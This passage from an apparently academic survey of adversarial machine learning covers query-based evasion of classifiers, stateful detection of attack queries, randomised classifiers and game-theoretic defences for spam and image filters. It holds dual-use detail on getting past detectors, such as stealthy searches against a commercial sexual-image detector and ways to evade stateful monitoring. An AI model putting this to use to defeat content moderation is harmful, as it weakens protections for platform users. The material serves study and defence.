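Debenedetti and colleagues applied the idea to label-only searches on ImageNet photographs, treating the original label as the flagged one. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the median straight-line distance to 10. The totals for the two stealthy versions, and the flagged count for stealthy HopSkipJump, are calculated from ratios the researchers reported.

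| Search method | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| Stealthy OPT | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | about 1.1 million | about 610 |

Counting only flagged queries doesn't change the ranking of the four existing methods. The ranking changes only after a redesign, which moves OPT from last place to ahead of the original HopSkipJump. OPT estimates the slope by measuring the distance to the boundary in many directions, and each measurement can be made with only one flagged query. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump test random tilts, about half of which are flagged, and the adversary can't tell in advance which ones will be.

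Stealthy HopSkipJump saves about 340 flagged queries but makes over 1.1 million additional queries, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query is worth making more than about 3,300 ordinary ones. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that it is worth making 1,000 to 10,000, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter in 2023. Facebook, for example, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photos in one album. The stealthy version could therefore be better or worse than the original.

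The case for stealth is much clearer when the attacker tries to minimize the largest change to any pixel. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images with a search called RayS and a stealthy version of it. The original needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172, while the stealthy version needed 311, with 79 flagged. At seven violations per account, the original would need 25 accounts and the stealthy version 12. The attack was harder than on research models, probably because real image files allow only 256 levels of brightness, which prevented the search from making finer changes. The changes it found were visible, though the images still showed the same content.

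Later papers question whether these savings are enough. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries would alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises the stealthy searches for neglecting the cost of ordinary queries. The figures above support this criticism. Even if a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, stealthy HopSkipJump's 1.1 million ordinary queries cost more in total than its 610 flagged ones.

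Flagged queries are a particular problem for an adversary who wants to guarantee near-optimality, because a lower bound on the MAC requires positive labels. In the earlier two-feature example, 12 of the corner search's 15 queries got a positive label. With 100 features, the search must get at least one positive label in each of its 200 directions, unless the adversary already has a good lower bound. At seven violations per account, 200 positive labels require 29 accounts.

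### Recognising a search from its queries

A defender can also look for signs of a search in the queries themselves. A search along the boundary makes many small changes to the same input, so its queries resemble one another much more than the inputs of an ordinary user do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, describe a detector based on this, which works in four steps:

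1. Store a compact description of each image that an account submits, computed by a neural network that gives similar images similar descriptions.
2. Compare each new image with the account's earlier ones and find the 50 most similar.
3. Raise an alarm if the average distance to these 50 is below a threshold.
4. Clear the account's record after an alarm, and suspend the account.

They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs would raise an alarm if submitted in random order. One existing attack set off 288 alarms in an average of 14,720 queries, and another set off 6,377 in 325,200, which is about one alarm every 51 queries in both cases. The detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison, so it raised each alarm almost as soon as it could. The attacks could still succeed, but only if the attacker could keep opening new accounts.

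An attacker who switches accounts after every 50 queries never sets off an alarm, but needs almost 300 accounts for a search of 14,720 queries. Needing that many accounts is little protection where they are practically free. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts, using short fingerprints of parts of each image. It detected every attack tested, and when it also rejected the suspicious queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

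These results did not hold against adversaries who adapted to the defence. Chen and colleagues had tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries, but still set off at least 100 alarms per attack. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, however, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised the success rate of attacks on four such defences, including these two, to almost 100%, from almost 0% against the best defence.

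A defender could respond by treating less similar queries as suspicious too, but this causes more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analyse this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* and derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these defences. If a service receives a million images a day, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 1,000 false alarms daily. The rate may be much higher in practice than for a random mix of photographs, since a security camera, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical frames.

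Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, try to tell these cases apart by the sequence of scores the classifier produces. They expect the scores of similar camera frames to vary independently over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores form a pattern. Their method collects similar queries, using a looser standard of similarity than earlier defences, then discards the groups without such a pattern. The defender can do this even if users see only labels, because it still has the scores.

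Lee and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 100% with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for an existing defence. These rates apply to whole sequences of queries, so they aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 0.1%, which applies to single images. A 6% false-alarm rate is still high if attacks are rare. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 is an attack. Even if the method caught it, it would also raise about 60 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, and suspending every flagged account would mostly punish innocent users.

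The method also detected Feng and colleagues' attack, but that attack was designed to defeat defences based on similarity alone. The result doesn't show whether the method would detect an adversary who also tried to disguise the pattern in the scores.

Monitoring can't detect an adversary who makes no queries and relies on a substitute model trained on other data. It will probably also miss one who trains a substitute on the detector's answers to ordinary, unrelated inputs, as in Vorobeychik and Li's argument, because these queries look like normal use. However, some of the queries would have to be malicious examples, and the detector would flag most of those.

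### What attackers do in practice

There is little evidence that criminals use the methods described here. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose 2022 paper is titled *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, couldn't identify any attacker who had computed gradients to evade a real system, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of concrete evidence of such attacks on intrusion detectors. It adds that outsiders can't normally query these detectors, and that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

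Collections of supposedly real cases don't help much either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to attack it.

Attackers also evade detectors by a simpler method, which is to exploit the software that extracts the features instead of searching for the classifier's boundary. Xu and colleagues noticed that some of the malicious PDFs in their collection were deliberately malformed so that security tools would misread them but the victim's PDF reader would still open them. When the researchers rewrote the files in a standard form, they found that nineteen were duplicates of others, which they took as a clear sign of attempted evasion.

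The lack of known gradient attacks is weak evidence that defenders can ignore them. A defender sees an evading input only if something else exposes it, and the input rarely shows how the attacker found it. Attackers may also not have needed gradients because simpler methods worked. If so, they could switch to better methods once defenders block the simple ones. Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the best, much as Xu and colleagues' program did.

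The worst-case model is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast of what most attackers will do, but its main purpose is to give a lower limit, the MAC, on the cost for every attacker, however skilled. The assumption that queries are free and unnoticed is easier to challenge, and whether it is reasonable depends on where the detector runs. It is far too generous to an adversary facing an intrusion detector inside a company's network, but it is realistic for a detector that runs on the adversary's own computer, as Chrome's phishing filter did. There the adversary can test any number of inputs without risking an account or leaving a record for the defender.

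## Classifiers that answer at random

The searches described so far rely on a detector that always gives the same input the same label. A defender can instead make the labels partly random, for example by choosing between two classifiers at random for each message or by adding noise to the features before classifying them. Every input then has some probability of getting a positive label, so a version that passed once may fail the next time. This makes the search longer, but the attacker won't necessarily have to change the message more to evade detection.

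### The MAC when labels are uncertain

A random classifier has no fixed negative set, so the MAC needs a new definition. Nelson and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for the risk of being caught:

RMAC(f, A) = inf { A(x) + λ·P(f(x) is positive) : x is any input }

The number λ is what the adversary loses if the detector flags the input.

This formula is a corrected version. The one in Nelson and colleagues' position paper uses the probability of the negative label, which would penalise the adversary for getting through, and covers only negative instances. Nelson's 2010 dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, extends it to all inputs but keeps the negative label. With that label, if the detector always flagged the target, the formula would give zero for sending it unchanged, so the minimum would always be zero. Both texts also state that for a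 deterministic classifier the formula should give the ordinary MAC as long as λ is at least that large, which is true only if the penalty applies to the positive label.

Suppose a message is worth 6 to a spammer and each deletion costs 1. A lenient filter lets the message through after one deletion, and a strict filter after five. The provider tosses a fair coin for each message to decide which filter to use.

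| Version sent | Cost of changes | Chance of being caught | Total with λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| One deletion | 1 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Five deletions | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Although the randomised MAC of 4 is less than the strict filter's MAC of 5, the provider may prefer the coin toss. Against either filter alone, the spammer does best by making enough deletions to get every message through, but against the mixture the spammer does best by making one deletion and losing half the messages. If the message were worth more than 8, the spammer would make all five deletions and every message would get through the mixture.

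### An even mix or none

Vorobeychik and Li, who argued that an adversary can copy any deterministic classifier a defender can train, also studied copies of a random one. Suppose the defender uses classifier h₁ with probability p and h₂ otherwise, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The adversary sees an unlimited number of labelled inputs and fits the single rule that matches them best. A perfect copy of h₁ is wrong whenever the defender uses h₂ on an input where the classifiers disagree, which has probability Δ(1 − p). A perfect copy of h₂ is wrong with probability Δp. The adversary chooses the better of the two, so its error rate is

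Δ·min{p, 1 − p}.

To frustrate the copy, the defender has to use the less accurate classifier some of the time. Let h₁ be the less accurate one, with error rates ε₁ ≥ ε₂, and let β between 0 and 1 be the weight the defender puts on frustrating the copy. The defender then maximises

β·(copying error) − (1 − β)·(own error).

As p rises from 0 to 1/2, the copying error and the defender's own error each grow at a constant rate, so if any mixing in this range helps, an even mix helps most. Above 1/2, the copying error falls while the defender's error keeps rising. The best policy is therefore either an even mix or no mixing, and the even mix is better if βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂).

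If Δ = 0.1 and the error rates are 7% and 4%, mixing is worthwhile when 0.1β > 0.03(1 − β), that is, when β exceeds about 0.23. The even mix raises the copying error from 0 to 5% and the defender's own error from 4% to 5.5%.

Better training shrinks this benefit. Wherever two classifiers disagree about whether an input is malicious, one of them is wrong, so Δ can't exceed ε₁ + ε₂. With error rates of 2% and 1%, the copying error is at most 1.5%. Vorobeychik and Li saw the same effect in spam filters trained on Enron email. They split the features in half, trained a filter on each half and chose between the two at random. This made the filters harder to copy, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew, probably because the filters became more alike.

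The best policy also depends on the kind of attack. In Vorobeychik and Li's model of a targeted attack, the adversary makes one input that is certain to evade one of the classifiers. If the defender uses the other, the input still evades detection with probability 1 − Δ. An adversary who targets h₁ succeeds with probability 1 − Δ(1 − p), and one who targets h₂ succeeds with probability 1 − Δp. The defender's best choice is p = 1/2, which makes these probabilities equal, whatever the error rates. Even then, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 95% in the example.

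An indiscriminate attack tampers with a broad range of inputs. In the simplest version, it spoils the same share of correct answers whichever classifier the defender uses. Mixing classifiers then only adds the mistakes of the worse one, so the defender should always use the better one. An exception is when the worse classifier is much harder to attack and mixing leads the adversary to attack it. Vorobeychik and Li regard spam as closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, fraudulent mail written for a particular victim, as closer to a targeted one.

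### Averaging the noise away

The copying error is weak protection because it measures only how badly the adversary predicts the random choice between classifiers. An adversary who can repeat a query can find out where the two classifiers disagree. If each classifier is used half the time, an input on which they disagree gets the same label ten times in a row with probability 1/512. Vorobeychik and Li acknowledge that an input that evades every classifier in the mixture always succeeds, whatever the probabilities, but they doubt that such an input is always easy to find.

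The adversary needs to repeat a query more times when the probabilities are close together. Suppose an input passes either 60% or 40% of the time, and the adversary wants to know which. A majority vote over 65 queries is wrong about 5% of the time, and one over 131 queries about 1%. The adversary can save queries by stopping as soon as one label leads by 12, which takes 59 queries on average and is wrong in 0.8% of cases. The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the difference between the probabilities, so telling 51% from 49% with a 1% error rate takes about 13,500 queries.

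In a long search, each vote has to be more reliable, since a single wrong one can spoil the result. The corner search for convex positive sets needs up to 1,200 queries with 100 features and ε = 0.1. If the classifier gave its more likely answer to each query only 60% of the time, the adversary would have to repeat each query about 460 times to have a 99% chance of getting every vote right. That is about 550,000 queries in total, which would take nine months at 2,000 emails a day, compared with less than a day for the original search.

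Repetition also exposes the adversary. Of the 131 queries in one vote, the detector would flag between 50 and 80, which would use up 8 to 12 accounts if each allowed seven violations. Identical queries are easy to recognise, and a defender can make them useless by always giving the same message the same answer. The adversary would then have to vary something unimportant, such as the punctuation, to get a new random answer. None of this protects a detector that runs on the adversary's own computer.

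Random answers can also reveal information about the classifier. Suppose a logistic regression flagged each input with the probability it had computed. The adversary could estimate that probability by submitting the same input repeatedly and averaging the answers, then work out the score. Measuring a probability near one half to within a percentage point takes about 9,600 queries, so obtaining the 101 scores needed to recover a linear filter with 100 features would take about a million queries.

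Nelson and colleagues report Biggio, Fumera and Roli's argument that random classifiers resist evasion because each query reveals little. They left open whether such classifiers provably need more queries, and whether any family of them is searchable. An even mix of two linear classifiers seems to be searchable under ℓ1 costs. The inputs that both classifiers flag form a convex set, so the corner search can find a low-cost way past at least one of them. The inputs that neither flags also form a convex set, so the search for convex negative sets can find a low-cost way past both. The adversary then adds λ/2 to the first cost and compares it with the second. Repeating each query about 20 times is enough for a search of 10,000 queries, so randomness makes this search longer but not infeasible.

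An adversary who needs only one success can keep resending the same input without measuring anything. If the input passes 10% of the time, sending it 22 times gives a 90% chance that at least one copy gets through. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) therefore defines the attacker's success rate in a way that includes the number of samples submitted. The average matters more to a spammer who sends millions of messages, and a filter that passes each message 10% of the time still stops 90% of them.

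### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Work on image classifiers usually gives the attacker a fixed budget and measures adversarial risk, the expected share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong when the attacker may move each input by a limited distance. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove an exact formula for a random mixture:

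risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − expected matching penny gap

The gap at an input is the share of classifiers in the mix that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share it can fool with the same change. Suppose one filter misses a message if the word "pills" is deleted, another misses it if "urgent" is deleted, and the spammer can delete only one word. The spammer can fool either filter but not both at once, so in an even mix the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

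A mixture therefore has a lower risk than every member if the expected gap is larger than the members' average risk minus the lowest risk of any available classifier. In Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' toy example with four data points, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mix of two has a risk of 1/4.

However, they also prove that when there are only two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given mixture. To see why, suppose the defender picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, keeps it fixed, and flags every input that the mixture flags with a probability above t. If the attacker can reduce a malicious input's probability of being flagged to 0.3 but no lower, the mixture misses it 70% of the time. The threshold classifier misses it if t is above 0.3, which also has a probability of 70%. The same reasoning applies to harmless inputs,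 so the average risk over all thresholds equals the mixture's risk, and at least one threshold must do at least as well as the average.

For the two filters that look for "pills" and "urgent", this means blocking a message either if at least one filter flags it or only if both do. At least one of these rules has an adversarial risk no higher than that of the even mix. The rule may not belong to the original family, since a combination of two linear classifiers is generally not linear. Randomness can therefore help a defender who is restricted to a simple family, but it can't help if the family already contains all such combinations.

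*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to remove the randomness. The defender draws the random numbers once in advance and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. If the number of draws is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of options open to the adversary, the vote's adversarial loss is, with high probability, close to the random classifier's. The defender then gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated, so repeating it reveals nothing new.

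*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, proving that a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier. The argument with thresholds doesn't work there because the attacker is penalised for changing inputs. An attacker who knows the threshold can make exactly the changes needed, whereas one who faces a mixture may be penalised for changes that fail. This is why the spammer gave up half the messages in the example with the lenient and strict filters. When adversaries weigh the penalty against the chance of success, as the randomised MAC assumes, randomness can therefore protect better than any deterministic classifier.

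In their proof, Pinot and colleagues start with any classifier and find the best attack on it. They then add a second classifier, the best response to that attack, and use it a small part of the time. Attacks that were certain to succeed now sometimes fail, though some new ones become possible. In their illustration, 8 attacks succeed against the original classifier and 7 after retraining on altered inputs. With a mixture, 6 of the original 8 attacks succeed only half the time, the other 2 still always succeed, and 3 new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

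*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both sides may randomise, there is always a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by switching. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomness can also help against an attacker with a fixed budget when there are more than two labels. It constructs data for which randomness significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identifies three conditions the data must meet for any improvement. A detector that only separates malicious from harmless inputs can't benefit in this way.

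### Randomised networks under a better attack

Pinot and colleagues also tested a mixture of two neural networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first network on altered images, the usual way to make a network robust, and the second on images altered to fool the first. Under a gradient attack designed for mixtures, the first network alone classified 42% of images correctly, and the mixture classified 55% correctly.

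Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the attack was at fault. It follows the slope of the members' average loss, which can lead to an input that fools no member even when fooling one is possible. Suppose one linear detector passes an input if x₁ is at least 1, and another if x₂ is at least 1. The attacker's input starts at the origin and can be moved a straight-line distance of up to 1.2. The averaged slope leads diagonally to about (0.85, 0.85), which both detectors still flag. Moving to (1, 0) would evade the first detector and so succeed half the time.

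Their own attack, ARC, takes the members one by one. For each, it works out the change that would fool that member, combines it with the changes made so far and keeps the result if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They trained new mixtures by Pinot and colleagues' method and measured accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet):

| Images | Robust network alone | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
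|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the weights of the mixture and used ARC throughout, accuracy was always highest with all the weight on the robust network, which means not mixing at all. This answers a possible objection that the earlier comparison was unfair because the single networks faced an ordinary gradient attack instead of ARC.

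The formula for the risk of a mixture may explain this result. The mixtures used the robust network about 90% of the time. If the other network had almost no robustness, the members' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.9 × 45.7%, or 41%. The mixture's accuracy was almost the same, at 40.7%, so there is no sign of a matching penny gap.

Even a mixture of networks with different weaknesses wasn't robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested an even mix of three networks trained to differ in their weaknesses, each of which resisted about 87% of the attacks designed for the others. If an attacker could only target one network at a time, the mix should have kept well over half its accuracy. The averaged attack reduced its accuracy to 43.4%, but ARC reduced it to 14.9%, so ARC must have found changes that fooled several networks at once for most images. Testing whether attacks transfer from one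 network to another can therefore make a mixture look much safer than it is.

These results concern particular training methods and don't rule out better ones. Dbouk and Shanbhag's later paper, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), proves that a random mixture's adversarial risk is never higher than that of its worst member. By contrast, a deterministic ensemble that averages its members' scores can be easier to fool than any of them. But verifying robustness may be difficult when the attacker also chooses at random between several changes. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that checking whether a given set of classifiers is robust against every such attack is NP-hard.

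## Classifiers designed for an adversary who responds

A defender can make the MAC as high as they like by flagging more inputs, and a filter that blocks all mail has an infinite MAC. It is harder to raise the MAC without flagging many harmless inputs. Most methods try to predict how the adversary will respond to a classifier, then choose the classifier that works best after that response.

### A spam filter that expects disguises

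*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which each side knows the other's costs. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through, and every change to a message has a cost. For each message, the spammer finds the lowest-cost version that the filter passes and sends it if that cost is less than the gain. Otherwise, the spammer sends the original.

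The filter is naive Bayes, so its score is a sum over features. If changes differ in both cost and effect, finding the lowest-cost set that evades the filter is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. For example, suppose the score has to fall by at least 7 points, and three changes lower it by 4, 5 and 3 points at costs of 3, 4 and 2.5. A spammer who picks changes in order of points per unit of cost takes the 4-point change and then the 5-point change, for a total cost of 7. The best choice is the 4-point and 3-point changes, which cost 5.5 in total.

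Dalvi and colleagues make the problem manageable by rounding the scores to whole numbers. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by w using only the first i changes. The spammer either skips change i or makes it, so

F(i, w) = min{ F(i−1, w), cᵢ + F(i−1, w − gᵢ) },

where cᵢ is the cost of the change and gᵢ is the number of points it takes off. A computer can fill in a table of these values in time proportional to the required reduction multiplied by the number of possible changes.

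The new filter then works out how often spam will look like a given message x′ after the spammer has disguised it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose that in a large batch of mail, 20 legitimate messages and one spam message look exactly like x′. An ordinary filter passes x′. But if x′ is also the easiest disguise for 400 other spam messages, 401 of the 421 messages that look like x′ will be spam. The new filter blocks x′ unless false alarms are very harmful.

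Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. Getting a message through was worth 20 to the spammer, enough to pay for 20 added words, 20 synonyms or 200 added characters. These are the results when a false alarm costs the filter ten times as much as a missed spam message:

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by new filter | False alarms, ordinary filter | False alarms, new filter |
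|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Adding words, at a fixed cost each | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but the new filter missed no more spam than the ordinary one had missed when the messages were unaltered.

The drop in false alarms comes from a risky assumption that spammers will disguise any message the old filter would block, whenever doing so is worthwhile. If such a message arrives undisguised, the formula gives it zero probability of being spam, so the new filter passes it. A spammer who sent the original anyway would get through.

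Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's classifications and disguised the spam to evade that model. When the spammer could only add words, the game never settled. The added words became common in spam, so they stopped indicating legitimate email and the spammer switched to others. The old words then disappeared from spam and indicated legitimate email again. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values but was always higher than that of a plain naive Bayes filter.

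### When the defender commits first

The new filter in the 2004 game is the best response to a spammer who is still trying to evade the old one. In a leader-follower model, which economists call a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a classifier, the adversary sees it and responds, and the defender takes this into account when choosing. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, write the defender's problem as choosing weights w to minimise

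Σ ℓ(f_w(x), −1) over harmless x + Σ ℓ(f_w(O(w, x)), +1) over malicious x,

plus a penalty on large weights. Here f_w is the classifier's score, ℓ is the loss for a wrong or doubtful answer, and O(w, x) is what the adversary sends instead of x when the classifier has weights w. The problem is hard because changing w also changes the adversary's response.

A filter with a single score shows what the defender gains by planning ahead. Suppose legitimate mail scores evenly between 0 and 4 and spam evenly between 6 and 12. Any threshold from 4 to 6 separates them perfectly. But if spammers can afford to lower their scores by up to 3, the results depend on the threshold:

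| Filter blocks scores above | Spam that gets through | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | none |
| 4 | 1/6 | none |
| 3.5 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | none | 1/4 |

For each point the provider lowers the threshold, every spammer must cut their message's score by one more point. Moving the threshold from 5 to 4 blocks no additional legitimate mail, but a learning algorithm that ignored the adversary would not favor the lower value. Below 4, the provider can block more spam only by also blocking legitimate mail.

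Strategic classification concerns a similar game in which honest people respond too. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose score reaches a threshold, and only applicants with a true score of at least 6 will repay. If everyone is willing to pay for up to 3 extra points, a threshold of 6 lets in people with true scores as low as 3. A threshold of 9 gives loans to exactly the applicants who will repay, but those with true scores between 6 and 9 have to pay for points unrelated to whether they will repay. To set the threshold, the bank has to know how many points applicants are willing to buy. If they will buy up to 4, a threshold of 9 lets in everyone with a true score of 5 or more.

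The bank can correct all its errors by moving the threshold because good applicants also adjust. But most legitimate senders don't rewrite their emails to get past a spam filter, so a stricter filter blocks some of their mail. Bulk senders who authenticate their mail to meet Google's requirements are a partial exception.

### Retraining until no new evasion appears

Li and Vorobeychik solve the leader-follower problem for linear classifiers with Boolean features, considering two kinds of adversary. One looks for the lowest-cost evasion and uses it if the cost is within a budget. The other weighs the cost of changes against how harmless the result looks.

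They turn the game into a mixed-integer linear program, in which 0/1 variables record which attack each adversary chooses. Every malicious training example counts as a separate adversary, and the number of possible attacks is exponential in the number of features. They therefore group the examples into 100 clusters and start with a short list of random attacks. After solving the program, they compute each adversary's best attack on the resulting classifier, add any new attacks to the list, and solve the program again. They report that this method significantly outperformed several earlier ones.

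The answer depends on how accurately the attacks are predicted. For the adversary with a budget, Li and Vorobeychik use a version of Lowd and Meek's search for Boolean features, which may find an evasion that costs almost twice the minimum. If the budget is 10 and the MAC is 6, the search could return an evasion that costs 11, and the defender would wrongly assume that this adversary gives up.

Their cost function can also treat swapping a word for a synonym as a single change. The penalty on weights encourages the filter to use few words, so it might learn to block "cheap" and ignore "inexpensive", which adds little accuracy on past spam. If the predicted spammer can swap one for the other, training favors keeping both.

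For larger problems and other kinds of classifiers, Li and Vorobeychik propose a retraining method called RAD:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious example, compute the adversary's best response to that classifier.
3. Add the new responses to the training data, labelled malicious.
4. Train again, and repeat until no new responses appear.

When the method converges, the training data already contains the adversary's response to the final classifier for every malicious example. The total training loss includes the loss on all these responses, and the other terms can't be negative, so the classifier's loss against the adversary is at most its training loss. Retraining therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss the defender cares about. The process always stops if there are finitely many possible inputs, and in Li and Vorobeychik's experiments it took between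 5 and 20 rounds. The method performed nearly as well as the exact method and could handle much larger problems.

The bound applies only to the training examples and the modelled adversary, so it doesn't cover new spam or a spammer with a different budget. It may also be loose, because the training data still includes responses to earlier classifiers that no adversary would use against the final one. For many classifiers, finding the adversary's best response also requires a heuristic that changes one feature at a time. Li and Vorobeychik restart the heuristic from random points, and in their tests a few restarts were usually enough to find the best response.

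### Training against the worst change in a ball

Adversarial training is the usual way to make neural networks robust. It gives the adversary a fixed budget r and minimises the average of the worst loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

min over θ of E[ max { L(f_θ(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ r } ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The adversary can make any change inside the cost ball without penalty, but none outside it. If the classifier correctly labels every point in the ball around a malicious input, that input's MAC is at least r. The training objective does not reward raising the MAC further.

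For a linear classifier, the worst change of size r lowers the score by r‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. In the earlier example with weights (2, 1, 0.5), the target scored 3 above the threshold and the dual norm for ℓ∞ costs was 3.5. If every feature can change by 0.5, the score falls by 1.75 and the target stays 1.25 above the threshold. Adversarial training is therefore the same as ordinary training with each example's score moved by r‖w‖_q towards the wrong side, so the learner has to balance the benefit of large weights against the easier evasion they allow.

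For a neural network, the trainer has to search for the worst change. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, search with ten gradient steps, each changing each pixel value by up to 2/255, and cap the total change at 8/255. They estimate that each training iteration then takes nine times as much computation. The search can miss the worst change, so robust training doesn't replace a certificate.

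This formula lets the adversary change harmless inputs too, which suits image recognition but can badly distort a detector. In the example with a single score, suppose the filter is trained against changes of up to 3 points in either direction, with both kinds of error weighted equally. The best threshold is 7, which protects legitimate mail from changes that nobody would make but lets two thirds of the spam through. The leader-follower model, in which only spammers respond, gives a threshold of 4.

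RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares robust image classifiers under a limit on the change to each pixel value. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, or any stronger known attack. The CIFAR figures in the table come from RobustBench.

| Images and largest change | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
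|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best overall, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best overall, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best under AutoAttack, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Bartoldson and colleagues made the best CIFAR-10 model, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked first in June 2026. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (2026), where Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The ImageNet model's reported robust accuracy may be slightly too high, because a more specialised attack lowered the CIFAR-10 result of a model made with the same technique from 75.28% to 73.10%.

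For the ordinary network, the attacks found an evasion within 8/255 for every image. As far as anyone knows, adversarial training raises the MAC above that limit for almost three quarters of the images. Proven robustness is much lower. One network on the leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an ordinary accuracy of only 44.73%.

In the table, the best robust model on CIFAR-10 is only about one percentage point less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary model, but it is also much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture where published figures existed. On average, the robust models were 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These benchmarks don't separate malicious from harmless inputs, but a similar loss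 would be serious in a spam filter, which would be useless if it blocked an extra 8% of legitimate mail.

Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to measure how robustness grows with model size, data and computation. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at around 90%. By their estimate, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

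### Detectors that added content can't fool

Much of the evasion described so far works by adding harmless content. A monotone detector prevents this because adding content to an input can never change its label from positive to negative. In a linear filter that counts words, this means no word has a negative weight. Padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail then doesn't help, so the adversary has to remove or disguise something.

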